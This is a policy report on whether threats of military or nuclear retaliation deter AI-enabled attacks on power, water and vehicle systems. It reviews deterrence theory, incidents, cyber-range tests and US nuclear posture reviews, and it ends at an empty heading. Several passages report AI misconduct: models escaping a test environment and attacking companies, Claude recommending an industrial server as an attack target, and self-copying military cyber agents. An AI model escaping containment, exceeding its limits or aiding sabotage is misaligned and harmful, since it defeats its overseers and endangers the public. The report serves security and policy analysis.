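# Can Threats of Military or Nuclear Retaliation Deter AI-Enabled Attacks on Critical Infrastructure?

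## What it would take for a military threat to stop a cyberattack

Cross-domain deterrence tries to prevent one kind of attack by threatening a different kind of response. Here the attack is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot go long without, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. The threatened response is military force, up to and including nuclear weapons. Several governments publicly keep that option open, and the growing role of AI in hacking has made it more urgent to know whether the threat prevents such attacks.

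Suppose a country's power grid fails on a winter evening, leaving hospitals on generators, and engineers trace the failure to intruders in the utilities' computers. People chose the target and may have approved some of the steps, but AI agents searched for weaknesses, picked a way in, moved from machine to machine and sent the commands that opened the circuit breakers. The intelligence agencies suspect a foreign government but cannot yet prove it. The cabinet can impose sanctions, hack the suspect in return, order an airstrike or escalate further, but deterrence has already failed. It could have worked only earlier, while the attacker was still weighing the operation and had some idea, right or wrong, of how the victim would respond.

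The case is hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. In December 2015, malware cut power to about 225,000 users of the Ukrainian grid for three to six hours (Nye, 2017, *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*). In October 2026, China-linked hackers used an AI-powered tool, Artex, to target more than 200 organizations in 14 countries within 11 days, and AI agents automated much of the operation, according to Sabin (2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*). Early the next month, someone tampered with the refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in a single night. Russia was suspected, and some suspected Iran. No clear evidence tied that attack to AI. AI companies reportedly rehearse for the aftermath of a cyberattack on power or water. Lawson (2026, *The Day After 2*) objects that cyber policy has used such scenarios in place of evidence for thirty years.

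### Punishment and denial

Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe they will lose more than they gain by acting. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, such as with an airstrike in response to the blackout. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed or to matter, such as by keeping a warehouse of spare transformers.

Nuclear strategists made little use of denial because no defence could stop a large missile attack, so "deterrence" came to mean mostly punishment. Cyber strategy began with denial. Elliott (2011), in *Deterring Strategic Cyberattack*, judged a comprehensive defence to be the most effective protection for infrastructure, and denial also doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is. But punishment is still debated because defence has limits. Nye expects at least some operations by a major power's military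 or intelligence agencies to get through most defences, and the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues more broadly that strategies built mainly on defence and resilience are proving inadequate.

Nye borrows a list of possible punishments from the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, ordered from least to most belligerent: diplomatic, economic, cyber, physical force and nuclear force. All except cyber are cross-domain responses to a cyberattack. A government's threat of sanctions can therefore be believable while its threat of nuclear war is doubtful, even though both are cross-domain. Evidence that threats of sanctions work is of little use in judging whether nuclear threats would.

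### Four conditions

*Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Drewien, 2019), a lecture from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, describes deterrence as the sum of capability, credibility and communication. Deterring cyberattacks also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. Describing these requirements as a sum is slightly misleading, because a surplus in one cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, even a very strong air force does not deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

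Capability is the easiest condition for a military power to meet, because everyone knows roughly what bombers and missiles can do. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) points out that a cyber weapon is hard to display because it depends on a flaw that the other side can repair. This is one reason to look for punishments outside cyberspace.

Communicating the threat is harder, because the attacker has to know which act would bring the response. In *Cyber Red Lines*, Tennant, Nolan and House found the idea of a red line for cyberattacks on infrastructure still immature. Part of the difficulty is technical, since the methods used to gather intelligence inside a network also prepare the way for disrupting it. If the red line were intrusion, the threat would cover ordinary espionage, and few governments would believe it. Drawing the line at destruction would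 still let a state gain hidden access to a grid in peacetime and wait, a practice called pre-positioning.

A threat is credible to the extent that the other side believes the government would carry it out. Drewien asked whether a nuclear threat against a cyber threat is credible. Nye compares the problem to the Cold War defence of West Berlin, when Europeans asked whether Washington would sacrifice New York to save Berlin. American troops in the city made the commitment more credible, because the Soviet Union could not take Berlin without killing Americans. It is difficult to say what would do the same for a threat to retaliate over an attack on an electrical substation.

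Deterrence also depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that an aggressor is deterred only by the prospect of getting caught. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, with three audiences. The victim's government wants high assurance before it acts, and can draw on spies as well as network forensics. The attacker knows what it did but cannot know how good the other side's intelligence is, and that doubt has some deterrent effect. The public may want proof that the government would rather keep secret. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first withheld how it knew who was responsible, and many technical experts did not believe its claim. First impressions can also be wrong. Many people blamed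 Russia for a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang as responsible.

AI probably makes this condition harder to meet. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to produce more attacks that are difficult to attribute, because it puts more distance between attackers and their attacks. Attribution is also harder when outsiders can get the same tool, because its use is then weak evidence of who attacked. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Sabin that he had tested Artex himself.

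Formal models combine these conditions into one inequality. The threat deters an attack if the harm from retaliation, multiplied by the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, is greater than the attacker's expected gain.

### Control systems and connected vehicles

An industrial control system consists of the computers and controllers that run a physical process. Sensors measure temperature, pressure or voltage. A controller compares each reading with a target value and sends a command to a valve, motor or switch, while operators watch on screens and can step in. An intruder who changes the target value, the command or what the screen shows can make the equipment damage itself. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges this way, even though they were not connected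 to the internet.

States may use force in self-defence against an armed attack. Nye explains that whether a cyber operation amounts to one depends on whether it destroys property or causes injury or death. An operation that burst a dam would reach that threshold, but stealing files rarely comes near it.

Connected vehicles are also control systems, with software between the driver and the brakes. Brundage and colleagues described attacks that make self-driving cars crash, for instance by altering a stop sign so that the car's AI misreads it. Their more serious point was that a single attack can make many machines fail together if one server directs them or they all run identical AI. Sabotaging one car is a crime, but sabotaging ten thousand on the same morning would be an attack on a country's transport.

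### Two meanings of "stabilize"

A military threat might be called stabilizing because it makes attacks fewer or milder. In nuclear strategy, though, crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or escalating. The blackout shows how a threat can reduce attacks but weaken crisis stability. If the government had promised to bomb anyone who attacked its grid, it might well have deterred some attackers. But once the power was out, it would have to bomb on incomplete evidence or admit that it was bluffing, and an adversary that expected an airstrike would have a reason to hit the government's airfields first.

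In *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) found that fear of nuclear retaliation limits cyber aggression by discouraging catastrophic attacks on infrastructure. They also found that hackers can get into nuclear command and control, the warning, communication and decision systems a state uses to direct its nuclear forces. The intruder cannot reveal this access without losing it, so the victim stays confident in a deterrent that may no longer work and takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

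Lindsay and Gartzke observe that when deterrence works in one place, challengers look for a way around it. A series of small disruptions, each below the level that would justify a military response, can therefore be a sign that the threat is deterring the most serious attacks.

### Which attackers have something to lose

Retaliation against a nuclear-armed state can hit almost anything it values, but that state can strike back, which makes threats of the most severe retaliation less credible. Economic ties can also discourage an attack. A Chinese attack that crippled the US grid would damage China's own economy, and Nye counts such entanglement as a separate reason for restraint. North Korea also has nuclear weapons but has few such ties, so entanglement restrains it less.

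A military threat against a state without nuclear weapons is easier and less dangerous to carry out, because the state's bases, ports and refineries are within range and it cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such states may still be hard to deter. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said that he worries less about China wrecking infrastructure than about renegade lesser states with nothing to lose. A state may also not act as a single decision-maker. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of acceptable risk.

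Proxies work for a state while pretending not to. "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a Romanian blogger, released Democratic Party emails in 2016 and seems to have been a front for Russian intelligence. The sponsoring state has plenty of targets for retaliation, but the victim has to prove the connection first, and states use proxies to make that difficult.

Criminals have money and liberty to lose, so police, sanctions and better defences are the way to deal with them. An airstrike on a gang would also be an attack on the country where it is based. Terrorists, at least those who seek martyrdom, are the usual example of people no threat can deter, but Lindsay and Gartzke suspect that governments overestimate how often this is true. Successful military campaigns against terrorists ought to deter others, so the problem may be uncertainty about how well the campaigns work. Nye adds that defences can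 discourage both criminals and terrorists.

How much the difference between these groups matters depends on who can shut down a grid. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a set of slides from the US Naval War College, records one argument optimists make, that only a limited number of actors matter because serious operations are difficult. AI weakens that argument. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a RAND paper, holds that a shortage of expert staff is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI agents will ease the shortage. If so, more actors will be able to carry out serious operations, including some with no military bases to bomb in retaliation.

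An AI may also attack without any person or government having decided to. An analysis in Just Security (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other companies, though OpenAI had not intended this and had tried to contain them. A threat of retaliation might make a developer more careful, but it could not have changed OpenAI's decision to attack, because OpenAI never made one. Generous and colleagues doubt that retaliation would deter a capable AI outside all human control.

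### From nuclear strategy to AI

Countries practiced cross-domain deterrence long before the term existed. Britain, for example, relied on its navy to discourage invasion by larger armies. Scholars developed deterrence theory after 1945, when nuclear weapons made the harm from a war exceed any conceivable gain, and they concentrated on using nuclear threats to prevent nuclear war.

Attacks on Estonia's networks in 2007 and Georgia's in 2008, along with Stuxnet, advanced the discussion. The term "cross-domain deterrence" seems to have emerged at US Strategic Command around 2010, when the Pentagon invited scholars to a working group on the subject. They worried about attacks that couldn't be traced, and about threatening military retaliation for what turned out to be a nuisance. Hurel and Mott sort the views that followed into five loose schools: those who borrow from nuclear deterrence, sceptics,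 advocates of resilience, advocates of cross-domain deterrence, and proponents of "persistent engagement", who want constant friction with adversaries inside their networks. The last group considers deterrence the wrong central strategy for cyberspace, but accepts that threats of conventional force still apply to cyberattacks with the effects of an armed attack.

Early work on AI-enabled attacks was a forecast. The report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, looked about five years ahead and was written before AI agents could run an intrusion. In November 2025, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) still advised governments to prepare for AI that plans and executes attacks, though when it would arrive was unknown. By July 2026, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported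 that researchers had found AI being used to spot flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

### Why success is hard to see

Officials and journalists have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and Nye asks whether none has happened because deterrence worked. It may have, but attackers may also have lacked the skill, seen nothing to gain, feared for their own economies or been saving their access for a war. An attack prevented by a threat looks the same as one that nobody planned. The explanation matters because it affects what to expect next. If fear of retaliation kept the grids running, it may continue to do so. If the main protection was the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, AI is now removing it, and the lack of such an attack so far is little evidence that the threat works.

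The effect of a warning is hard to judge even when its date is known. Eight days before the 2016 US election, the US reportedly used a hotline to warn Russia about its hacking, and Russian activity then seemed to slow. The Obama administration counted this as a success for deterrence, but critics replied that Russia had already got most of what it wanted. Determining whether the warning worked would require records of Russian leaders' discussions and reasoning.

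Researchers have therefore studied the question indirectly. Technical tests measure what AI can do to a control system, and official declarations show what governments want adversaries to believe. Strategists examine whether adversaries should believe it. Mathematical models are used to predict what a calculating attacker would do. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), for example, models a state that studies its victim's ability to trace an attack before striking power grids and ports. Survey experiments measure when the public would support retaliation. In wargames, people make the choices under pressure. In the July 2026 exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. Only the record of real incidents involves real attackers, and it consists mostly of attacks that went ahead.

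## Tests and reports of AI-enabled attacks on control systems and vehicles

Governments reserve military retaliation for cyberattacks that do grave physical harm, and such attacks have been rare. The threat of retaliation would matter much more if AI made these attacks likely than if it mostly led to more thefts and nuisance attacks, because few attackers would believe that a government would respond to those with an airstrike.

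### Why cyberattacks have mostly stayed small

Sulmeyer describes three limits on cyber attackers. He blames a shortage of experts most, but attackers have also struggled to predict what an operation would do and to work within complicated secrecy rules. They have therefore almost always used cyber weapons tactically, for limited aims, and rarely achieved the broad, lasting effects he calls strategic. He expects AI to affect all three limits, but not equally.

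The war in Ukraine is the usual example of the labour problem. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion, although many experts had predicted a sweeping cyber offensive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that sophisticated attacks take, which make it hard to have one ready when the army needs it (CNAS, 2025).

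In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) trace nearly all the weaknesses of cyber weapons to the people who operate them. They draw on Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations, so a faster attack usually means a weaker effect or less control. Bahrami and colleagues think this trade-off comes from how quickly people can pick targets, build tools and rebuild them after use, so automation can ease it. Two of the five researchers work at Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for offensive operations.

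Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), and their findings give reason to doubt that staff time explains so much. They found that AI can reduce the effort of moving from office computers to control systems, but the attacker still has to understand the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process, its safety limits and the engineering of the particular site. The evidence was strongest for attacks in which AI assisted people or worked semi-autonomously, and weaker for AI compromising infrastructure on its own.

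The disagreement depends on what kind of knowledge attackers lack. Some is general expertise, such as how a certain make of controller works, which a model may already have or could learn from a manual. Some is specific to one site, such as which pump feeds the hospital or what the operators will do when an alarm sounds. Extra experts, human or artificial, cannot deduce this information and have to steal it or watch the plant long enough to work it out. Once someone has stolen the engineering drawings, AI can read them quickly.

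Thapa and colleagues also searched only for work published up to January 2026, and most of the relevant attacks and tests came later.

### What AI did in real operations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably run by the Chinese state, that had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations. Anthropic reported that November that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding login details that did not work. The hackers sought information and did not disrupt any physical systems.

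The case supports Sulmeyer on the shortage of experts. Irregular, an AI security company, concluded in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that a general-purpose model with ordinary tools can cover much of the workload of an advanced intrusion team. But spying is more forgiving than sabotage because, as Bahrami and colleagues point out, a spy can wait and needs to succeed only once, while an attack supporting a military campaign has to work at a set time and often more than once.

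An intrusion in Mexico came closer to physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One victim was Monterrey's water utility, where the attacker was looking for data and asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server connecting the office to the industrial equipment and, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, identified what it was without having been given any industrial background. Claude then recommended the server as a target, and an attempt to break into the control systems followed.

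Dragos, an industrial security company, judged the tools neither novel nor particularly sophisticated, SecurityWeek reported, but Claude had cut days or weeks of development to hours. The choice of target is more worrying than the speed, because the attacker in Monterrey had shown no interest in industrial systems before learning from the AI that one was within reach. Still, doing damage with a control system takes much more knowledge than recognizing one. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), that knowledge takes years to acquire, and attackers have generally not had that time.

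In the summer of 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, suspected Iranian hackers attacked American water systems. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key part in the attacks. At about the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, found that AI had reduced the time and skill hackers need to understand specialized equipment. Previously, they had to obtain the device itself or study its manuals. Experts agreed that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers get in.

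The American warning concerned a script, which is only one part of an operation. The British case is even less clear, because nobody had said publicly what kind of plant the hackers attacked or which devices they reached. A security executive at Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reported that GreenJuliett, an Iranian government-backed group also known as CyberAv3ngers, was building AI into its operations. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who were using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. By late 2026 the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future saw signs that the group had set up software for using several AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between servers probably belonging to the group and servers hosting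 Claude. Part of the group's infrastructure looked ready for use, though the firm had not seen it aimed at new targets. These findings are evidence of preparation, but they don't show what AI contributed to any attack.

The attacks on refrigeration show how hard that contribution is to measure. In October 2026, a month before the wider European attacks, hackers disrupted the cooling at hundreds of French supermarkets. Recorded Future's analysts think GreenJuliett or an affiliate was probably responsible, but they have not tied the group's servers to the attacks or established whether AI played a role. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) that the French case was not an AI attack. The equipment was obsolete, connected directly to the internet and protected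 by default passwords. But an Israeli incident responder said that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers learn quickly how to manipulate industrial refrigeration.

Both may be right, since Horne was explaining how the attackers got in and the Israeli responder was talking about what they did with the equipment. The security company Claroty tested how much AI could help with learning about a device by using it to recreate six months of its own research on one manufacturer's refrigeration equipment. This took 28 minutes and cost about $6. Claroty already knew there was something to find and could check the answer more easily than an attacker could. Even so, a saving of that size removes most of the time and money needed to learn about a mass-produced device.

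Supermarket refrigeration is also an easy case because hundreds of shops use the same equipment, and raising the temperature obviously spoils the food. The site-specific engineering that Thapa and colleagues describe hardly matters there, but it matters much more at a refinery or a large power station, where the equipment is partly built to order and has separate safety systems.

An executive at Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving the rise in industrial hacking more than AI was, and that the Iranians had "taken the gloves off". If so, the summer's attacks are weak evidence of whether a threat of force would deter Iran in peacetime, because Iran was already at war with the country that would have made the threat.

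### Tests on simulated industrial networks

Controlled tests can separate the AI's contribution from the attacker's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a many-step attack without help. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, while "Cooling Tower" includes an industrial control system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

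Weeks earlier, no model had completed the Cooling Tower range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI warned that this did not mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had never reached any. An updated version of the model later completed the range.

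A success rate of three in ten is unreliable for a government that wants a particular power station to fail at a particular hour. But an attacker who doesn't mind which plant fails can try several. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

Those odds apply only to the simulation, which favoured the attacker. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access already gained. The Decoder adds that there were no security tools and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. Unlike a real plant, the range was also built so that an attack could be completed. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), concluded that tests now probably need people defending the network, because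 AI has outgrown the simpler settings. AISI is adding active defences to its own ranges.

The speed of improvement matters as much as any single score. AISI also tests models on shorter tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks the models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

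Anthropic later examined the same question for general ability in the technical report on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Its measure suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress continued from the higher level at about the old rate. The measure does not isolate hacking, so it is only indirect evidence. But even the longer of AISI's two doubling times is short compared with the years a utility takes to replace old equipment. Several stronger models have come out since May, so the Cooling Tower result is best read as a minimum.

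Tests on actual industrial devices are narrower. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in September 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known flaw to work on another industrial controller. They concluded that AI had made such attacks easier, but that significant obstacles remained to carrying them out without human guidance. Human specialists chose the problem and directed the work, so this was the kind of assisted hacking that Thapa and colleagues found best supported.

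Defenders can use the same abilities. According to Anthropic, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. Operators can repeat such an attack after changing their defences to see whether the change worked. Such tests help deterrence by denial, but only at utilities with the money and staff to act on the results.

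### Cars, buses and ships

The best-known vehicle hack did not use AI. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a laptop several miles away to cut power to the wheels of a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. At low speed, they could also disable the brakes. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The demonstration showed that outsiders could reach a moving car's controls through its internet connection, although the work took two specialists a long time and stopped only one car.

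In *Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles* (2019), Skanda Vivek and three colleagues simulated traffic with randomly stalled cars and applied the result to the streets of Manhattan. Stalling about 20 percent of cars at rush hour stopped traffic across the city, except in small, isolated areas where a driver could still move slowly around a few blocks. Stalling about 10 percent slowed traffic enough to delay ambulances and fire engines. These percentages refer to all cars on the road, so if 40 percent of cars had an internet connection, an attacker would need to stop half of those to reach the 20 percent level.

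The simulation left out collisions, which would worsen the effects. It also assumed that an attacker could reach that many vehicles at once, which is the hardest part. Cars from different makers run different software and connect to different servers, and the researchers suggested dividing the networks further so that no single break-in could reach enough cars.

Later findings show that some of those servers were poorly protected. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers reported a weakness in Kia's online systems, since repaired, that would have let a stranger locate, unlock and start millions of cars, but not control their steering or brakes. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong. Ruter found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory stop the bus,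 though not drive it. This access was an ordinary feature for updates and diagnostics, and a government that could compel Yutong to use it would not need to hack the bus.

More recently, US officials have been investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sabin cites.

In the vehicle research, AI is mostly the target of attacks. Some cars carry software that uses machine learning to detect false messages between their components. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, measured how long an attacker would need to produce messages that fool such a detector. The test used recorded data on a desktop computer and covered three types of detector and about 92,000 altered messages. A larger model slowed the attack considerably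 for two types of detector but not for the third. Earlier work by the same group found that the attack reduced a detector's accuracy by roughly 70 percent and that training the detector on altered messages helped.

The experiment assumed that the attacker was already inside the car's network, and it did not involve a moving car. Barletta and colleagues describe research on this kind of attack as limited and at an early stage. The vehicle studies therefore provide better evidence of what a mass attack could do to a city than of how much AI would help someone carry it out. Claroty's refrigeration result suggests that AI might help a good deal, because cars of the same model are as similar to one another as supermarket freezers are.

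### Which attacks could be grave enough for a military response

States could threaten infrastructure on a large scale before AI agents existed. The UK and EU governments blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. ABC News reported that 500,000 people could have lost power in winter if the attack had succeeded, about twice as many as lost it in Ukraine ten years earlier. Most countries can cope with a blackout of a few hours. Whether a blackout becomes a disaster depends mainly on how long it lasts and whether the attacker destroys equipment that takes months to replace.

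Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to lengthen such outages. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If repair crews need three days to restore a substation, an attacker who disables one every six days keeps one out of service half the time, while an attacker who disables two a day keeps six out at once. The shortage lasts as long as the attacks continue, even though each outage is temporary. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks could in this way do lasting damage comparable to bombing.

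The arithmetic is sound, but the attacker would have to keep finding ways in while the defenders learned from each attack. After the first few substations failed, engineers would disconnect the rest from outside networks and run them by hand where they could. Ukraine recovered quickly from Russia's cyberattacks in 2022. An AI that found new weaknesses faster than defenders fixed them would change the outcome, but nobody has shown an AI doing this against a defended grid.

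A state could also lose control of an AI weapon it has built. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this is a credible route to catastrophe and does not require superhuman AI. Such a weapon could keep operating by copying itself, whereas physical weapons run out of fuel and ammunition. States have a reason to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life gives them leverage. Smaller powers might also want an automatic system that retaliates if their leaders are killed or cut off, as a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent. Dubber and Lazar think these incentives will push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

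When Dubber and Lazar wrote their paper, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberattack agent. They went through the seven stages of a standard model of a cyberattack and found AI tools that could handle each one nearly alone, except the last, in which the attacker carries out the mission. They thought the remaining problem was combining the tools. Mythos Preview has since completed whole cyber ranges, which removes some of that doubt, at least for undefended networks. How much harm such an agent could do is less certain. Dubber and Lazar place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of what they call catastrophic, and no cyberattack has come close to that.

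Official forecasts are more modest. Horne expects Britain to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, such as attacks with AI-powered ransomware. His agency thinks AI is more likely to extend existing techniques than to find entirely new vulnerabilities. This suggests more incidents like those at the water utilities and supermarkets, which are costly and sometimes dangerous but not nearly serious enough for most governments to bomb another country in response.

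Two kinds of attack could plausibly go beyond that. The first is a long regional blackout in winter, with equipment destroyed at many sites, which would kill people. Attackers would still need detailed knowledge of those sites, so for now probably only states could do it, though AI would let them prepare more targets with the same staff. The second is disabling very large numbers of vehicles at once, which could kill people through crashes and stranded ambulances. This would require much less local knowledge because the machines are identical, so a group without a state's engineers would be more likely to cause harm on that scale through a manufacturer's server than through a power station.

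## What governments have said they would do

Governments that threaten military retaliation usually describe the attack by its effects, such as mass deaths or the loss of nuclear warning systems, without specifying whether the attacker used missiles or malware. A winter blackout that killed thousands could therefore qualify under several official texts that do not mention power grids. Because the wording is vague, a government could also decide afterwards that it did not qualify.

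A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use force. It is better evidence of what the government wants its adversaries to believe than of what the government would do, because military plans are secret and a leader can depart from them in a crisis.

### The American wording from 2010 to 2022

The Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) is the periodic document that sets out the purposes of the US nuclear arsenal. In the 2010 version, the Obama administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" that put vital American or allied interests at stake. It did not define "extreme". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* pointed out that this left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack by Russia, China or a state violating its non-proliferation obligations. The policy therefore did not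 rule out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, although it did not name cyberattacks as a possible reason for one.

The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review set a high threshold for nuclear retaliation. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said officials could not find a believable scenario in which a chemical weapon did enough harm to warrant a nuclear response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR*. Few cyberattacks would come close to doing that much harm.

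The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued under the first Trump administration, added that the extreme circumstances in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a new term. Its examples included attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or partners, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The Pentagon did not say how many deaths or how long a blackout would make an attack "significant".

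Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, two of the review's main drafters, insisted that they had not widened the circumstances in which a president might use nuclear weapons. Weaver said that the Obama policy had ruled nothing out, and that the new examples were meant to keep adversaries from crossing the threshold for nuclear use by mistake. In *"WannaCry" About Trump's Nuclear Posture Review?*, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, saw a more important change. He warned that officials could keep adding to the new category until "extreme circumstances" covered fairly ordinary events. Weaver was right about what the 2010 text allowed. But in the 2018 text, the United States told adversaries for the first time that an attack on infrastructure might count as an extreme circumstance, and the threat could not deter them unless they knew about it.

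Much of the public argument was about a different passage, from a leaked draft of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* that HuffPost published in January 2018. The draft's section on Russia promised the president more options for deterring Russian strategic attacks, a category that might now include attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "in space and cyber space". The final version still lists attacks on NC3 and drops only the words about space and cyberspace, although Air Force Times' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* reported that the Pentagon had eliminated the line. Lewis thought the deletion obscured the meaning without changing it, while the National Security Archive (2018) found that the final text expressed the idea of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack on NC3 less plainly.

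The two sentences that cover infrastructure are the same in the draft and the final review, and the deleted words did not concern power grids or water systems. The controversy over the leak therefore did not soften the part of the threat most relevant here. The final review also kept a separate passage on preparing for the rapid growth of threats "including chemical, biological, cyber, and large-scale conventional aggression". Soofer and Weaver said that, to their knowledge, the leak had changed nothing, though Soofer added that he had never read the leaked draft.

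Three days before the review came out, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that a nuclear attack in response to "cyber" was "not supported by the document" (Pawlyk 2018, *Cyber Attack Wouldn't Merit Nuclear Strike*). "We never said cyber," he added. But he also said that the United States reserved the right to respond if an attack killed many people or interfered with nuclear command and warning. Air and Space Forces Magazine took him to mean that a cyberattack of "grand proportions" might bring a nuclear response (*Leaked NPR Draft Misinterpreted on Nuclear Response to Cyber, Selva Says*). That Friday, when reporters asked Soofer whether a "debilitating" cyberattack could bring one, he said "yes", in the right context. His example was an attack that caused thousands of casualties in an American city.

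Selva and Soofer disagreed less than it seemed. Selva denied that hacking in itself would bring a nuclear response, and Soofer confirmed that mass casualties might, whatever caused them. Still, anyone following the news in Moscow or Beijing would have read in one headline that a cyberattack wouldn't merit a nuclear strike and, days later, in another that it could. These conflicting headlines risked causing the misunderstanding that the new sentences may have been meant to prevent.

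The Biden administration dropped the list of examples. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* concluded that nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attack and also "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Officials had considered two stricter policies, which were promising never to use nuclear weapons first ("no first use") and declaring that U.S. nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack ("sole purpose"). They rejected both for the time being because competitors were acquiring non-nuclear capabilities that could do strategic-level damage, and because some allies were especially vulnerable to those capabilities. They also acknowledged that a nuclear threat against Russia or China might not be credible in some circumstances.

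The 2022 phrase "narrow range" sounds more restrained than the 2018 list, but its limits are unknown. It might include an attack that destroyed transformers across half the country in January, but almost certainly not a two-day blackout. In a November 2024 report to Congress on its nuclear planning, the Department of Defense described the new guidance as consistent with the 2022 wording.

### The 2026 nuclear strategy review

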